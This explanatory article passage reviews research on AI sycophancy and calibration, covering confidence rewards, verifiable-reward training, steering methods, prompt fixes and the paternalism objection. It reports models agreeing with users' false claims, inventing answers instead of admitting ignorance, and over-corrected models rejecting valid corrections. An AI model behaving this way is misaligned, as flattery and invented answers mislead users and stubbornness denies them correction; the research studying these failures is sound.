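They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Some examples lacked one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so uncertainty was often justified. The table compares this training with training on an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

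| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward including confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions. On unfamiliar ones, stated confidence was off by an average of 21 percentage points, down from 40 in the original model. A user who sees "30 per cent confident" next to an invented football score has a warning that ordinary training would not provide. But the model still gets a small positive reward for guessing, so this method encourages it to label its guesses instead of abstaining. Later training might also remove the label if raters prefer answers without it.

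### Questions without an answer key

None of these rewards can be used to determine whether someone should forgive a friend, leave a safe job or support a disputed policy. It may be possible to check part of the answer, such as how long the person's savings would last, but the advice also depends on their values and on events that haven't happened yet. A developer could reward only the checkable part, but human raters or an LLM judge would still have to score the rest. On contested questions, the developer would have to choose a side to write an answer key.

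Training on checkable questions doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy on other questions. Yang and colleagues tested two open models, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, before and after a final stage of training with verifiable rewards. Sycophancy scores rose in five of six comparisons, three for each model. Most increases were small, but OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions went from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent. The reason can't be determined from the study. Agreeing with an opinion is less clearly a fault than agreeing with an error, but training with verifiable rewards did not remove the models' tendency to agree with users.

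In the same study, before preference training, these two models and a third, SmolLM3 3B, already had sycophancy scores at least 92 per cent as high as their scores afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. If larger commercial models develop in the same way, removing the bias from ratings would leave most of the sycophancy in place, unless the new ratings favoured correction. The result is less informative about chatbots trained heavily on thumbs-up clicks, because none of these models was known to have been trained that way.

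### Correcting the model directly

A developer can write conversations in which the user is wrong and the assistant politely keeps to the right answer, then fine-tune the model on them. For preference training, each example needs a second answer in which the assistant gives in, so that the model learns to favour the first. The developer has to know the right answer when writing the examples, but hopes the model will apply the lesson to other subjects. Adding a penalty to the reward for agreeing with the user has a similar aim.

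Other methods change the model's internal activity without retraining it. *Μεταπτυχιακός φοιτητής βρήκε τρόπο να περιορίσει τα ψέματα και την κολακεία*, an October 2026 article on the Greek news site Gazzetta.gr, describes "Training-Free Task Vectors", a method that Gabriel Perin, a graduate student at the University of São Paulo, developed with researchers from Google and Google DeepMind. The method finds internal patterns associated with an unwanted behaviour and weakens them. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the sycophancy score from 92 to 15 out of 100 and the score for harmful answers from 95 to below 1.

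Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics stayed largely stable, but they don't measure whether an altered model still changes its answer when a user gives it a good reason. Changing a model too strongly can also make its answers incoherent. The researchers tested only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

The easiest correction is an instruction in the prompt. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) reports that, across six models, telling the model not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Sycophancy fell to nearly zero when the prompt asked the model to consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and the models still responded to genuine evidence. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the way users phrase their input also affects how sycophantic the response is.

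### When a model stops listening

A chatbot that never changed its answer would score perfectly on many sycophancy tests, but it would also reject valid corrections from users. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how often a model abandoned a right answer when a user objected without evidence. They separately measured how often it corrected a wrong answer when it received good evidence, either as a reference note or as the user's own claim.

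They trained four small open models on examples of resisting pressure, examples of accepting evidence, or both. These are some results for Llama 3.1 8B, as changes in percentage points.

| Questions and training | Gave in without evidence | Accepted evidence from a note | Accepted evidence from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known people and things, resisting only | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Little-known people and things, both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
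| Fact checking, resisting only | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Fact checking, both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| Mathematical reasoning, resisting only | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| Mathematical reasoning, both | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

In the mathematics tests, training the model to resist pressure over-corrected it. The model became 53 points less likely to accept a correct explanation from a user, but only 18 points less likely to accept the same explanation presented as a reference note.

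Training only on examples of resistance reduced unsupported changes of answer in 12 of the 16 pairings of four models with four sets of questions. In nine of those 12, the model also became worse at accepting evidence, though sometimes by only a few points. The four failures all involved Qwen3 8B, which rarely gave in before training and did so more often afterward. Adding examples of accepting evidence helped, but in seven of the 16 pairings the model still did not improve at both resisting unsupported changes and accepting evidence.

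Large commercial models show a similar pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions and a suggestion that contradicted the model's own answer. The suggestion was correct for half the questions. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of suggestions from users, compared with 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, which makes Opus look much less sycophantic. But when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Sonnet adopted 98 per cent and Opus only 27 per cent. Even if every suggestion Opus adopted from that source was correct, it rejected nearly half of the correct ones.

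The difference between the two models might partly reflect how sure each was of its first answer. Changing the instructions given to a single model avoids that problem. Prompts that warned against deferring to the user also made models less likely to follow reliable sources, and the drop in deference to users was closely correlated with the drop in following those sources (0.87 for the commercial models). When the researchers disabled a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, scores on standard tests stayed largely intact, but the models became worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources.

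Another of their experiments suggests why the two behaviours are hard to separate. Models followed a user's mistaken belief about as often when told that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. If they agreed mainly to please the reader, they should have agreed less often. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad conclude that models give a user's unsupported claim too much weight as evidence. Approval during training could still have contributed to that habit. Either way, a remedy has to teach the model to distinguish good reasons from bad ones, and any test of it has to include users who are right.

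### The objection that correction is paternalistic

A company that trains its chatbot to correct adults who prefer to be flattered may seem to be substituting its own judgment for theirs. This objection is strongest where no fact settles the matter, or where the user loses nothing by the choice. For example, a company that trained its chatbot to dispute users' moral opinions would be imposing its own opinions, and someone who picks an invented match report because it is fun to read has not made a mistake.

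But people also say they want accuracy. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which truthfulness was what people most often asked of AI. Even the participants who chose invented answers over admissions of ignorance rated accuracy as very important. A sceptic could answer that praising accuracy in a questionnaire is easy, and that people's choices are better evidence of what they want.

The shopping study gives a stronger reply because the same people rated the same chatbot twice. Satisfaction with the version trained on immediate ratings fell from 3.74 to 2.65 once participants learned how their decisions had turned out. They had more information the second time, but were not asked to adopt anyone else's values. Training on immediate approval would therefore have reinforced responses that participants themselves later rated lower.

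Hindsight doesn't answer the objection in every case. If a chatbot persuades someone not to apologise, they may remain satisfied for good, and the friend they hurt never rates the conversation. The argument for correcting that person then rests partly on protecting the friend, rather than only on what the person would want.

Training on approval also doesn't defer neutrally to users, because the developer decides when to ask for a rating and which ratings to use. Yang and colleagues point out that developers tend to benefit from the extra engagement that sycophancy brings, while users bear most of the risk.

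Developers can still let users choose a chatbot's tone, ask for fiction or decline unsolicited advice without rewarding false answers to factual questions. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) recommends giving less weight to user satisfaction when it conflicts with a needed correction, and rewarding justified disagreement without removing supportive behaviour. But the warmth experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to train a chatbot to be supportive without also training it to agree with false claims.
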